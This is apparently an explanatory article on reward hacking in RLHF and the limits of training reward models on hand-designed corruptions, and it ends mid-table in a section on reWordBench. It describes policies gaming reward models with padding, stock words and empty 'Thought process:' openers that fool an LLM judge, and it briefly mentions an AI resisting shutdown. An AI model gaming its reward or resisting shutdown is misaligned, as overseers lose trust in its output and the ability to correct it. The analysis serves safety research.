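# Anticipated and Unanticipated Exploits When Reward Models Are Trained on Hand-Designed Corruptions

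## What is a hand-designed perturbation family, and which exploits does it anticipate?

A reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number for how good the response is. Developers use one where no program can check the answer, as in counselling or fiction, and where paying people to rate every response would cost too much. Reinforcement learning trains a second language model, the policy, to write responses that score higher. The score is only an estimate of quality. An exploit is a kind of response that earns a high score without being good, such as an answer twice as long as it needs to be. Much of the literature calls the result "reward hacking".

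One common defence against exploits is to damage good responses by a fixed rule and train the reward model to score the damaged copies lower. Each such rule is a perturbation family. It covers a flaw that its designers anticipated, but the policy can exploit other flaws too.

### Training a reward model on pairs

The raw material is comparisons. For a prompt $x$, an annotator reads two responses and marks one as better ($y^+$) and the other as worse ($y^-$). Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, describe the usual construction: developers start from a language model that they have already fine-tuned on human demonstrations and add a layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, links the scores to the annotator's choices:

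$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Training then minimises the average of

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

over all the pairs. If the better response leads by 2 points, the pair costs 0.13. If it trails by 2, the pair costs 2.13, so most of the pressure falls on pairs that the model ranks wrongly or only just rightly. Only differences count: adding 10 to every score changes nothing.

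The formula also doesn't represent why $y^+$ won. If longer answers win more often in the data, a reward model can lower its loss by rewarding length. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, attribute much of the problem to the standard objective, which doesn't train the model to distinguish the qualities that make an answer good from those that merely accompany good answers.

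### Training a policy against it

Developers next freeze the reward model and train the policy against it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), the policy writes 16 responses to each prompt and the reward model scores them all. The update makes responses that score above the group's mean more likely and those that score below it less likely.

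Most set-ups also charge the policy for moving away from where it started. The measure of movement is the KL divergence, which is zero when the policy gives every response the same probability as before and grows as the two part ways. With $\pi_0$ for the starting policy and $\beta$ for the price of movement, the objective for a prompt is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

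and the policy that maximises it has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To prove the result, we rearrange the objective into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$.

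So the optimum is the starting policy with each response reweighted exponentially by its score. If two responses were equally likely at the start and one scores 2 points higher, the optimum makes the higher-scoring one about 7 times as likely as the other with $\beta = 1$, about 55 times with $\beta = 0.5$, and about 3,000 times with $\beta = 0.25$. These ratios are the same whether the 2 points came from quality or from an exploit.

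Actual training only approximates this optimum. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) treat the reweighting as an idealised form of reinforcement learning and compute it directly on 8,192 sampled responses per prompt. Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one here.

### When the reward rises and quality falls

Early in training, reward and quality usually rise together. Overoptimisation is the later stage, when the reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Detecting it requires a second measure that isn't used in training, called the gold score.

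The classic measurement comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels, and the policy trained against a small one while the large one supplied the gold score. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the gold score followed

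$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

under reinforcement learning, and $R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$ when the small model merely picked the best of $n$ samples. The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the reward model, among other things. The best-of-$n$ curve is the easier one to read: it peaks at $d = a/2b$, and by $d = a/b$ all the gain has gone. A charge for KL divergence did not help much. It halted the policy earlier on the same curve without lifting the curve, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

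A gold score from another reward model can be unreliable, because the large model may have exploits of its own. Baldo and colleagues used outside benchmarks instead and found the same pattern in a current model. Their counselling policy peaked at 3.69 on MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health support conversations, and ended the 200-step run at 3.37. A fiction-writing policy fell from 58.9 to 54.8 on a creative writing benchmark. In both runs, the reward model's score kept climbing. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

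Adding ordinary preference data raises the best attainable gold score, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that this score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. Their theory assumes that whoever picks the pairs has no information about which response is better. Designers who corrupt responses deliberately break that assumption, because they know which response is better before they write the pair.

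### Families and corrupted pairs

Write $T_k$ for the $k$-th rule on the designers' list. Given a response $y$, the rule returns an altered response $T_k(y)$, and the designers decide beforehand which of the two should win. Where the rule does damage, the original wins, and $(y, T_k(y))$ is a corrupted pair. The reward model then minimises its ordinary loss plus the same loss over the corrupted pairs:

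$$L_{\text{aug}} = L_{\text{human}} - \lambda \sum_k \sum_{(x,y)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,T_k(y))\big)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the synthetic part contributes to the loss. Srivastava and colleagues use a loss of this form. They have a language model degrade an answer on one attribute, such as factuality, and add the resulting pair to the same sum as the human pairs. Another term covers pairs that should tie, which trains the reward model to ignore differences that are irrelevant to the question.

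The rule is more often an instruction to another language model than a piece of code. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, had GPT-4o-mini pad responses with filler and redundant sentences while keeping the meaning, and also remove details or substitute information while keeping the length. Much of the method's appeal is its scale, since they made about 945,000 altered comparisons from 50,000 human pairs. They then used a classifier to check that the meaning had changed only where it should have. Designers can also use the same kind of rule to test a finished reward model. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, tested with four perturbations: verbosity, capital letters on harmful words, repetition of harmful phrases, and deliberate misspelling.

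The idea is older than any of these. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed adversarial training for reward models, but acknowledged that nobody had a rigorous general definition of a perturbation. A list of rules lets researchers generate perturbations without such a definition.

This example applies three rules to one response. A user asks why pasta takes longer to cook in the mountains, and the original response $y$ is: "Air pressure falls with altitude, so water boils at a lower temperature, about 93 °C at 2,000 metres. The pasta sits in cooler water and needs a few more minutes."

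| Family | Corrupted version, which should lose to the original | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | "Great question, and one that many cooks ask! Air pressure falls with altitude, so water boils at a lower temperature, about 93 °C at 2,000 metres. In other words, the higher you go, the lower the boiling point. The pasta sits in cooler water and needs a few more minutes." | Two sentences that add nothing |
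| Inserted factual error | "Air pressure falls with altitude, so water boils at a lower temperature, about 83 °C at 2,000 metres. The pasta sits in cooler water and needs a few more minutes." | One digit |
| Truncation | "Air pressure falls with altitude, so water boils at a lower temperature, about 93 °C at 2,000 metres." | The sentence about the pasta is gone |

As an invented example, suppose a reward model without this training scores the original at 1.0, the padded copy at 1.6, the copy with the error at 0.9 and the truncated copy at 0.2. The loss is then 1.04 for the padding pair, 0.64 for the error pair and 0.37 for the truncation pair. Training corrects the padding pair most strongly, because the model scores the padded copy above the original. It also corrects the error pair quite strongly, because the original leads by only 0.1.

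The labels assume that a corruption made the response worse, and that assumption can be wrong. Truncation does harm here because the last sentence answered the question. Cutting the last sentence from a rambling response may well improve it, and the pair then teaches the reward model to prefer the worse response. Kim and colleagues always label copies with damaged content as worse than the original, but they don't label a response based on a change in length alone. They adjust one response in a pair to the length of the other and check whether a reward model's preference flips. If it usually does, they train on the length-matched pair with the flipped label. That label is based on a reward model's preference at equal length, which is not the same as a person's.

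The families also interact. Truncation pairs favour the longer response, while padding pairs favour the shorter one. If a list included padding but not truncation, a reward model could get every synthetic pair right by preferring the shorter response.

### Three grades of anticipation

Suppose a policy finds an exploit in a reward model trained on a list like this. How far did the list anticipate it?

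The clearest case of an anticipated exploit is a listed instance, an exploit that one of the rules would produce. For example, the policy opens its pasta answer with a compliment and repeats its main point in other words, exactly as the padding rule would.

An unlisted variant belongs to a listed kind but takes a form that no rule generates. For example, the pasta answer might gain an accurate but unwanted paragraph on vapour pressure. This is padding, but the rule in the table pads only with empty phrases. A real case occurred in the counselling runs of Baldo and colleagues. They collected 20 behaviours from a first run, most of them ways of inflating a reply, retrained the reward model on pairs built from those behaviours, and ran the training again. In the second run, the policy padded its replies with hypothetical scenarios, such as "maybe you'll feel X, or perhaps Y will happen". The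 first list included long-winded hypotheticals, but only when they were wrapped around a question.

An exploit is of a new kind if it resembles no entry on the list. The same second run produced replies of a single word or fragment, such as "Night.", which closed a conversation without acknowledging anything the person had shared. The first list's entries about length covered only replies that were too long. The brevity may be an overcorrection caused by pairs in which the longer reply kept losing, but nobody has tested this.

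Listed instances are anticipated exploits and new kinds are unanticipated, but variants of listed exploits are harder to classify. A padding family anticipates every sort of padding if we judge by what its designers had in mind, but only a few sorts if we judge by what its rule generates. People who disagree about whether a list "covers" an exploit are often using different standards, so it helps to treat variants as a separate category.

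Whether an exploit counts as a variant or a new kind also depends on how the designers wrote their rules. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run in which the reward came from a judge, a language model that compared each answer with a reference solution. The policy collapsed into writing only openers such as "Thought process:" with no reasoning after them, which the judge consistently rewarded. A truncation rule that cuts at a random point would occasionally produce such a response, but one that drops the last sentence almost never would. An exploit's classification can also change over time. The remedy in that work was to train on data aimed at these openers, which made the exploit an anticipated one.

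An exploit is "anticipated" if it is on the designers' list, but finding out whether the reward model has learned to penalise it requires measuring the reward model itself. The behaviours that Baldo and colleagues collected in their first run included stacked questions, where a reply asks two or more distinct things at once. They retrained on pairs built from that list, and stacked questions appeared again in the second run, under the same name. A language model spotted them by reading small samples of the policy's output, which shows that the policy still stacked questions but not how much reward it earned by doing so. The losing response in a pair could also show any of the 20 behaviours, so the training data may have contained few examples of this one. Still, an exploit can be on the list and in the training data and appear again in the next run. A reward model may also penalise an exploit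 that isn't on the list. For example, one that has seen enough padded answers may give a lower score to the paragraph on vapour pressure, even though no rule produced that paragraph.

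## Why would a policy find the exploits that the list leaves out?

Designers list the flaws they think of, but training selects for flaws that earn high reward, whether or not they are on the list. Some flaws, such as padding, are both easy to think of and often well rewarded. Whenever somebody patches the reward model and trains against it again, training selects anew for whichever flaws the patched model rewards.

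### Imagination on one side, reward on the other

A designer lists flaws that she has seen or can imagine, and that list doesn't depend on what a particular reward model happens to overrate. The fiction-writing policy of Baldo and colleagues came to overuse the word "galactic". It is hard to believe that anyone would have written a perturbation family for that word in advance.

Corrupted pairs do little to fill this gap by themselves. The training loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so features shared by the original and the copy mostly cancel. If a story and its padded copy both contain "galactic", the pair trains the reward model to penalize padding but doesn't directly train how it scores the word.

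The policy has no access to the list. To spread, an exploit has to appear occasionally in the policy's responses and score above the other responses to the same prompt. Anticipating an exploit therefore affects whether it spreads only if doing so lowered its score.

Closing one exploit then tends to make the others more common, because probabilities sum to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of a starting policy's replies are clean, 5% are padded and 5% stack several questions, and that the reward model scores both bad kinds 3 points above the clean one. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy writes 31% clean, 35% padded and 35% stacked replies. If a patch lowers the score of padded replies to that of clean ones, clean replies rise to 46% and padded ones fall to 3%, but stacked ones, which the patch didn't address, rise to 51%. The total share of bad replies still falls, from 69%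 to 54%.

A weak policy may never find the exploits that the list leaves out, because training can't reward a response that the policy never writes. If it samples 16 responses per prompt, as in the runs of Baldo and colleagues, an exploit that turns up in one response in a thousand will appear about once every 63 prompts, and one that turns up in one in a million will appear about once every 62,500. This rarity protects against exploits that earn reward only when complete. It protects less against those that earn reward gradually, such as padding, where one extra sentence earns a little and so encourages a second. The protection also weakens as policies improve. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) built nine flawed rewards across four environments, including a traffic simulation, and checked whether behaviour changed suddenly as the capacity of the trained model grew. *Defining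 and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) counts five of the nine as leading to reward hacking, so a flawed reward doesn't always do damage.

### A worked illustration

The next example also uses invented numbers, but it can be solved exactly. Four features describe a response: its quality and three flaws. Under the starting policy, each feature is an independent standard normal variable (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The reward model adds up the features with weights $r = (1, 1, 0.8, 0.6)$, so it rewards all three flaws. The true weights are $t = (1, -1, -1, -1)$.

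Training has a KL budget of 2 nats, the nat being the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural ones. Reweighting the bell curves exponentially by the score moves their centre by $r/\beta$ and leaves their shape alone. A move of length $d$ costs $d^2/2$ nats, so the budget buys a move of length 2, and the move that earns the most reward points along the reward weights:

$$\delta = \frac{2r}{\lVert r \rVert}, \qquad \text{change in true value} = \frac{2\,(r \cdot t)}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

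A patch in this illustration is perfect. It sets the reward weight of one flaw to zero and touches nothing else.

| Flaws patched | Shift in quality | Shift in third flaw | Reward gained | Change in true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.15 | 0.69 | 3.46 | −1.62 |
| First | 1.41 | 0.85 | 2.83 | −0.57 |
| First and second | 1.71 | 1.03 | 2.33 | +0.69 |
| All three | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | +2.00 |

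Every patch improves the policy in this example, but each of the first two also makes the policy exploit the third flaw more, because the part of the budget that went to the patched flaw is now split between quality and the remaining flaws. A developer who watched only the reward would see it fall with each patch, even though the policy was getting better.

The displacement depends on the fixed budget. Suppose the developers instead keep $\beta$ at its first value, 0.87. Each feature then shifts by its own weight divided by $\beta$, whatever the other weights are, so the third flaw stays at 0.69 until it is patched. As developers patch the three flaws in turn, the true value rises from −1.62 to −0.46, +0.46 and +1.15, and the KL divergence falls from 2 nats to 0.67. So with independent features, a patch drives the policy into other flaws only if developers use the divergence it frees, for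 instance by adjusting $\beta$ to hold the total near a target. They often do this, according to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024). The padded and stacked replies behaved differently because each reply was of one kind only, so making one kind less likely had to make the others more likely, even at a fixed $\beta$.

A patch can also make things worse. Suppose the budget is 2 nats, as before, but the first flaw is useless instead of harmful, with a true weight of 0. Opening every reply with "Okay" is roughly this kind of flaw. The unpatched policy now loses 0.46 of true value. Patching the useless flaw increases the loss to 0.57, because the policy shifts part of the budget it had used on that flaw to the two harmful ones.

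Many flaws that each earn little reward can also cancel the whole gain from higher quality. If we patch all three flaws in the original weights and add ten others, each with a reward weight of 0.1 and a true weight of −1, quality rises by 1.91 and each of the ten flaws by 0.19, so the total change in true value is exactly zero. A shift of 0.19 standard deviations is hard to notice by reading a few dozen replies, and patching one of the ten flaws recovers only about 0.19 of true value, whereas each of the first three patches recovered more than 1.

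The model assumes a fixed, finite list of flaws, which no designer has. It also assumes that harm is linear, so a smaller KL budget shrinks gains and losses alike but never turns one into the other. For the same reason, the model can't reproduce the rise and later fall in the gold score that Gao and colleagues measured. To do so, it would need an addition such as harm that grows faster than the flaw. For example, a little padding does a reader almost no harm, but a lot of it ruins the answer.

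### Attributes that the reward omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) attributes the decline to trade-offs. A person cares about $L$ attributes of the world but gives an agent an objective that includes only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. Increasing any attribute uses limited resources. Spending resources on the omitted attributes does nothing for the agent's objective, so if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value.

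That needn't be a disaster, since the lowest possible value may be tolerable. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the person's utility eventually falls below any given level. One condition is that, for every level of utility, the states that are feasible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, a big enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns on every attribute are enough for this, given some regularity conditions. The other condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. When both hold, neither a better choice of attributes nor a different optimisation algorithm helps. Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They tried every pair as the objective, and each eventually left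 the person worse off than at the start.

The theorem fits reward models imperfectly. A reward model takes the whole response as input, so it usually gives an attribute the wrong weight instead of ignoring it. There is also a limit to how bad a reply of limited length can be. And the theorem concerns optimisation carried to its limit, with no KL penalty. It still explains why an attribute that the reward doesn't capture is at risk, because the policy can sacrifice that attribute for something that raises the reward.

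The same work also shows that a person can keep benefiting from an efficient agent by replacing its objective at regular intervals. An efficient agent gives up an omitted attribute only in exchange for a mentioned one. If the agent can waste resources freely, replacing the objective doesn't help, and the best guarantee comes from switching the agent off at once. With an efficient agent, the person can mention the $J$ attributes that she currently values most per unit of resource. Near the current state, every gain on that objective is then a real gain for her. She can repeat these steps for as long as the agent moves slowly relative to her updates and the top $J+1$ attributes don't all matter equally. If the agent also leaves the omitted attributes untouched during each step, and she always mentions the most and the least valued attributes, the process converges to the best feasible state.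 These results require smooth trade-offs with diminishing returns.

Repeated patching somewhat resembles this procedure, but the person in the model, unlike a developer, sees the full state of the world and knows at each moment which attributes matter most to her. A developer who reads samples of a policy's output can't respond to an attribute's decline until she notices it. This comparison doesn't establish how well repeated patching works in practice.

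Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model effort instead of attributes of the world. An agent divides a limited amount of effort among $N$ dimensions of quality, with diminishing returns on each, and the evaluation covers only $K$ of them. The agent puts less effort into the unevaluated dimensions than the ideal division would. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug".

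That conclusion is stronger than the proof. The theorem shows that the outcome falls short of the ideal, but not by how much. Suppose two dimensions matter equally, quality in each is the square root of effort, and the evaluation covers only one dimension and accounts for half of the agent's motivation. The agent then splits its effort 80 to 20 instead of 50 to 50, and total quality drops by 5%. Wang and Huang also argue that a reward model with a single output covers only one dimension, however much input it receives. This seems wrong, because a single score that weighed every dimension correctly would cause no distortion. Distortion depends on whether the weights are right, and a perturbation family is an attempt to correct one of them.

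### A small average error can cost a lot

Suppose a reward model scores every response correctly except one in 10,000, which it scores 10 points too high. Its mean squared error on responses from the starting policy is 0.01, which would look excellent in a test. If the responses are otherwise equally good, the optimal policy with $\beta = 1$ writes the overrated response 69% of the time. The test gave this error little weight because the starting policy rarely writes that response, but training made the response common.

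Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove a general result about regret, the gap between the policy that training produces and the best one. A low enough expected error guarantees low regret, but how low it must be depends on the data. For any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions on which regret is still high, and similar problems remain under the kinds of regularisation that developers commonly use. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a related lower bound on regret that holds for every alignment algorithm. The bound depends on the reward model's error and on the starting policy's coverage, which is how much probability that policy already gives to the desired policy's responses. Both are worst-case results, so they show that bad cases exist but not that a typical reward model is one of them.

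Reward errors can also add up when a policy collects them repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an example in which the reward function gives a small reward for reaching an intermediate state on the way to the real goal. The policy with the highest average reward stays in that state forever.

Limiting KL divergence from the starting policy does help against rare exploits. With $\beta = 2$ instead of 1, the overrated response takes up only 1.5% of the output. If a response started with a probability of one in 10,000, a policy that always writes it has a KL divergence of 9.2 nats, so a limit of 2 nats rules that policy out. But the same limit still lets a policy write the response 28% of the time. It also does little to restrain exploits that were common from the start, as padding usually is.

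Kwa and colleagues work out when such a limit is enough. They treat the reward as true value plus an error. If the error is independent of true value and both have light tails, meaning that extreme values are exponentially rare, then loosening the KL limit keeps increasing the true value achieved, without bound if true value is itself unbounded. If the error has heavy tails, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy while being no better than it. These policies very occasionally produce an enormously overrated response.

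Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails. They also searched for strings of tokens with very high scores, but using the best one in 1% of responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.03. So heavy tails are probably not the main worry, at least for those models. The assumption that the error is independent of quality is more doubtful, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that its failure explains the declines that Gao and colleagues observed. The Gaussian illustration also violates this assumption, since each flaw raises the reward and lowers true value. If all three flaws had no effect on true value, the error would be independent of quality, and the policy would gain 1.15 even with no patches.

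Developers don't always want the protection of a KL penalty. *CARE-RFT* (2026) explains that the usual penalty on a token grows without limit as the starting policy's probability for it approaches zero. This keeps the policy away from both strange exploits and new ways of reasoning, and the paper's tests on the MATH benchmark showed larger gains without the penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that reasoning model, lists several training recipes that drop the penalty and still perform well. Keeping the penalty doesn't guarantee protection either. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found that a KL penalty delayed the collapse of the policy's responses but didn't prevent it, though the reward in that study came from the policy's own certainty and not from a reward model.

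### Can enough patches remove every exploit?

By the strictest standard, almost any imperfect reward model can be exploited. Skalse and colleagues call a reward hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the reward but lower on true quality. They prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that randomise, a reward avoids this only if it ranks every policy exactly as true quality does, or if either the reward or true quality is the same for all policies.

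The standard is so hard to meet because policies can mix responses. Suppose the true values of three responses are 3, 1 and 0, and the reward model scores them 3, 2 and 0, which ranks them correctly. A policy that picks the best or the worst response with equal probability has an average true value and an average reward of 1.5. A policy that always gives the middle response has a true value of 1 and a reward of 2. Moving from the first policy to the second therefore raises the reward but lowers the true value.

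The example also shows that the theorem implies little about ordinary training, because a policy that keeps improving its reward ends at the best response, where no harm remains. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. They also show that useful unhackable rewards always exist when the set of possible policies is finite. A KL limit doesn't create such a set, because if the starting policy gives every response some probability, the policies within any fixed distance of it still form a continuous region, and the theorem covers such regions. So the most developers can aim for by patching is a reward whose remaining exploits are too hard to reach, too rare or too mild to matter.

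### The next exploit is often a close relative

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that a new exploit will often resemble the old one. If a search settles on $X$ and a penalty then excludes $X$, the best remaining option is likely to be the most similar one that doesn't trigger the penalty. In the entry's example, an AI whose goal is human happiness plans to administer heroin. After its programmers forbid that, it turns to cocaine, then to a drug on nobody's list, then to paying humans to administer the heroin.

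The argument requires three conditions. Something must be searching for whatever meets the original criterion. The domain must be too rich for anyone to describe all the neighbours of $X$, unlike noughts and crosses, where one can check every square. And the system must lack an exact definition of what is valuable, unlike a chess program, which has an exact definition of a win. All three hold when a policy is trained against a reward model.

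*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports a small example. The policy had to write its thinking between a pair of tags before it answered, but some responses left the tags empty. The researchers added a reward for length, and some later responses contained extra sets of tags with no more thinking in them than before. The reward was a set of hand-written rules, which are easier to sidestep than a learned model.

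Arbital's *Patch resistance* gives two reasons why some problems keep coming back in this way, without calling them unsolvable. One is that an AI may resist shutdown because shutdown would get in the way of its goals, which has little bearing on padded answers. The other, which does apply to them, is that what people value is complicated. The outcome that scores highest under a simple rule is therefore rarely the one people value most, and each correction to the rule makes some new odd outcome score highest. The entry warns that patches that work at one level of capability will probably fail at a much higher one.

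Arbital also describes how early AI researchers tried to write logical rules for cases like a burglar alarm that an earthquake can also set off, and needed more and more exceptions. Causal models, which represent how the alarm, the burglar and the earthquake are connected, made those exceptions unnecessary. Similarly, if "a good answer" has a core that a reward model can learn, a few well-chosen corruptions might teach it, and the list wouldn't have to be complete. Arbital doubts this for human values in general. A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy* objects that sensible researchers won't build systems that maximise something minus a set of ad hoc exceptions, because such designs look hopeless anyway. Training on corrupted pairs differs somewhat from that design, since a reward model can generalise from examples and a fixed penalty can't.

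How far the reward model generalises depends on which internal features its judgements share. In the Gaussian illustration, suppose the patch for the first flaw also halves the reward weights of the other two, because the reward model detects all three partly through the same features. The true value after that patch is then +0.54 instead of −0.57, and the shift into the third flaw shrinks from 0.69 to 0.54 instead of growing to 0.85. Something similar can happen in the policy. Wang and Huang note that effort spent on an evaluated dimension may also improve a related one that nobody evaluates, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. In their model, this reduces the neglect of unevaluated dimensions but doesn't end it, as long as at least one of them is only imperfectly related to the evaluated ones.

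Shared features can also do harm. For example, training pairs that penalise padding can teach a reward model to favour short replies in general. We can't determine from theory alone which effect is larger, but we can measure it experimentally by training on some corruptions and testing on others.

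## Does training on listed corruptions protect against unlisted ones?

Training on listed corruptions protects a model against unlisted ones that resemble them, but the protection weakens quickly as the resemblance decreases. Researchers found this pattern in image classifiers before anyone looked for it in reward models. For language models, the most thorough tests examine judges that compare an answer with a reference solution. One such judge almost never accepted any of ten known trick responses. When other researchers tried a large pool of new trick responses on mathematics questions, the judge accepted at least one on nearly a tenth of the questions.

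### Image classifiers

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks from scratch to sort photographs into 16 categories, such as dog, car and chair. Each network saw images with a single kind of distortion, and it classified images with that distortion much more accurately than human observers did. On other distortions, it sometimes did slightly better than a network trained on ordinary photographs, and sometimes worse.

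Training on one kind of image noise gave networks little protection against another. Uniform noise shifts the brightness of every pixel by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on either one performed close to chance on the other. Training on more distortions didn't solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained one network on every distortion except uniform noise and another on every distortion except salt-and-pepper noise. Both networks reached high accuracy on all eight distortions in their training data but only 11% to 14% on the missing noise. A network trained directly on that noise got more than 70% right.

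Whether training on one distortion protects against another depends on how similar their effects are in the network's internal features. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, combined nine simple image changes into 512 training schemes and tested the resulting classifiers on 15 corruptions. For each scheme, they used a trained network's internal features to measure the distance between the average effect of a corruption and the scheme's nearest sample. Schemes with smaller distances tended to give lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. For example, training on overlaid, shifted copies of an image protects against motion blur, which it resembles, but training on colour changes doesn't.

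A model can learn to handle a corruption even when few of its training images resemble it. When Mintun and colleagues mixed noise and motion blur in the training data, the error on noisy images stayed low until the mix contained almost no noise. They also built a second benchmark from corruptions that, by their measure, were far from the usual ones. Training schemes designed for robustness did significantly worse on it, though some still beat ordinary training.

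These corruptions are random, but a policy under training searches for whatever raises its reward. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) studied a closer parallel, attacks that deliberately adjust an image, within a limit on the size of the change, until the classifier gets it wrong. The study trained 48 classifiers, each on images altered by one of eight attacks. It scored each classifier's accuracy against an attack as a percentage of the best accuracy achievable by training against that attack. The table shows the results of training against the most commonly studied attack, which limits how much any one pixel may change.

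| Size limit in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score on the trained attack | Mean score on six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Moderate training against one attack tripled the score on the others. Stronger training raised the score on the trained attack further, but the mean on the other six fell by a quarter. Lower accuracy on unaltered images may explain some of that fall, but probably not all of it. When Kang and colleagues instead limited the total change across the image, accuracy on unaltered images was even lower after the strongest training, at 68.3%, but the mean on the other six attacks was still 50.5.

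### Why resemblance matters

A short calculation shows why a corrupted pair might help against one unlisted flaw and do nothing about another. Take one small training step of size $\eta$ on the pair $(y, T(y))$. Write $p$ for the probability that the reward model gives to the wrong ordering of this pair, and $g(y)$ for the gradient of the score, which records how the score of $y$ responds to each parameter. Now consider another response $y'$ and an unlisted corruption $U$. The step changes the original's lead over its corrupted copy by approximately

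$$\Delta\big[r(y') - r(U(y'))\big] \approx \eta\, p\, \big[g(y) - g(T(y))\big]\cdot\big[g(y') - g(U(y'))\big]$$

Each bracket on the right describes what a corruption changes, as represented by the reward model. If the two changes point in similar directions, the product is positive and the step also lowers the score of the reply with the unlisted flaw relative to the original. If they are unrelated, the product is near zero and the step barely changes that relative score. If they point in opposite directions, the step raises it, as when training on a pair that penalises padding raises the score of replies that are too short.

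A careful edit, such as changing one digit, makes the bracket for $T$ narrow because the features shared by the pair mostly cancel. This makes the label trustworthy but limits what else the reward model can learn from the pair. The factor $p$ limits learning further. Once the reward model ranks the listed pairs confidently, it learns almost nothing from more of them about either listed or unlisted flaws.

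The formula holds only for small steps, and the gradients shift during training. Designers also can't use it to predict which flaws a particular reward model will treat alike. The two kinds of noise look similar to a person, but training on one gave no protection against the other.

### Training a reward model on paraphrases

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on reward models. It applied 28 transformations to RewardBench, a standard set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. None of the transformations should change the ranking. Some add quotation marks or typing errors, while others translate the text into Spanish and back or rename the variables in a program. In the mathematics questions, the correct response always presents its final answer in one format and the incorrect response in another, so one transformation swaps the formats.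 That swap alone cut one reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%.

They then trained a reward model on only one kind of change, paraphrase. A language model rewrote each training response, and the loss penalised any difference between the two scores. With $s$ for the human rating, $\tilde y$ for the paraphrase and $\alpha = 10$, training minimised the average of

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

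A reward model should give both items in each of these pairs the same score. The pairs test whether a model that learns to ignore wording also learns to ignore typing errors and swapped formats. The table gives percentages for standard training first, then for training on paraphrases.

| Part of the benchmark | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on transformed text | Drop on paraphrases | Drop on the other transformations |
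|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 90.5 | 78.3 → 82.6 | 5.0 → 1.4 | 15.9 → 8.3 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 → 66.4 | 54.1 → 57.7 | 6.6 → 6.4 | 17.1 → 8.9 |
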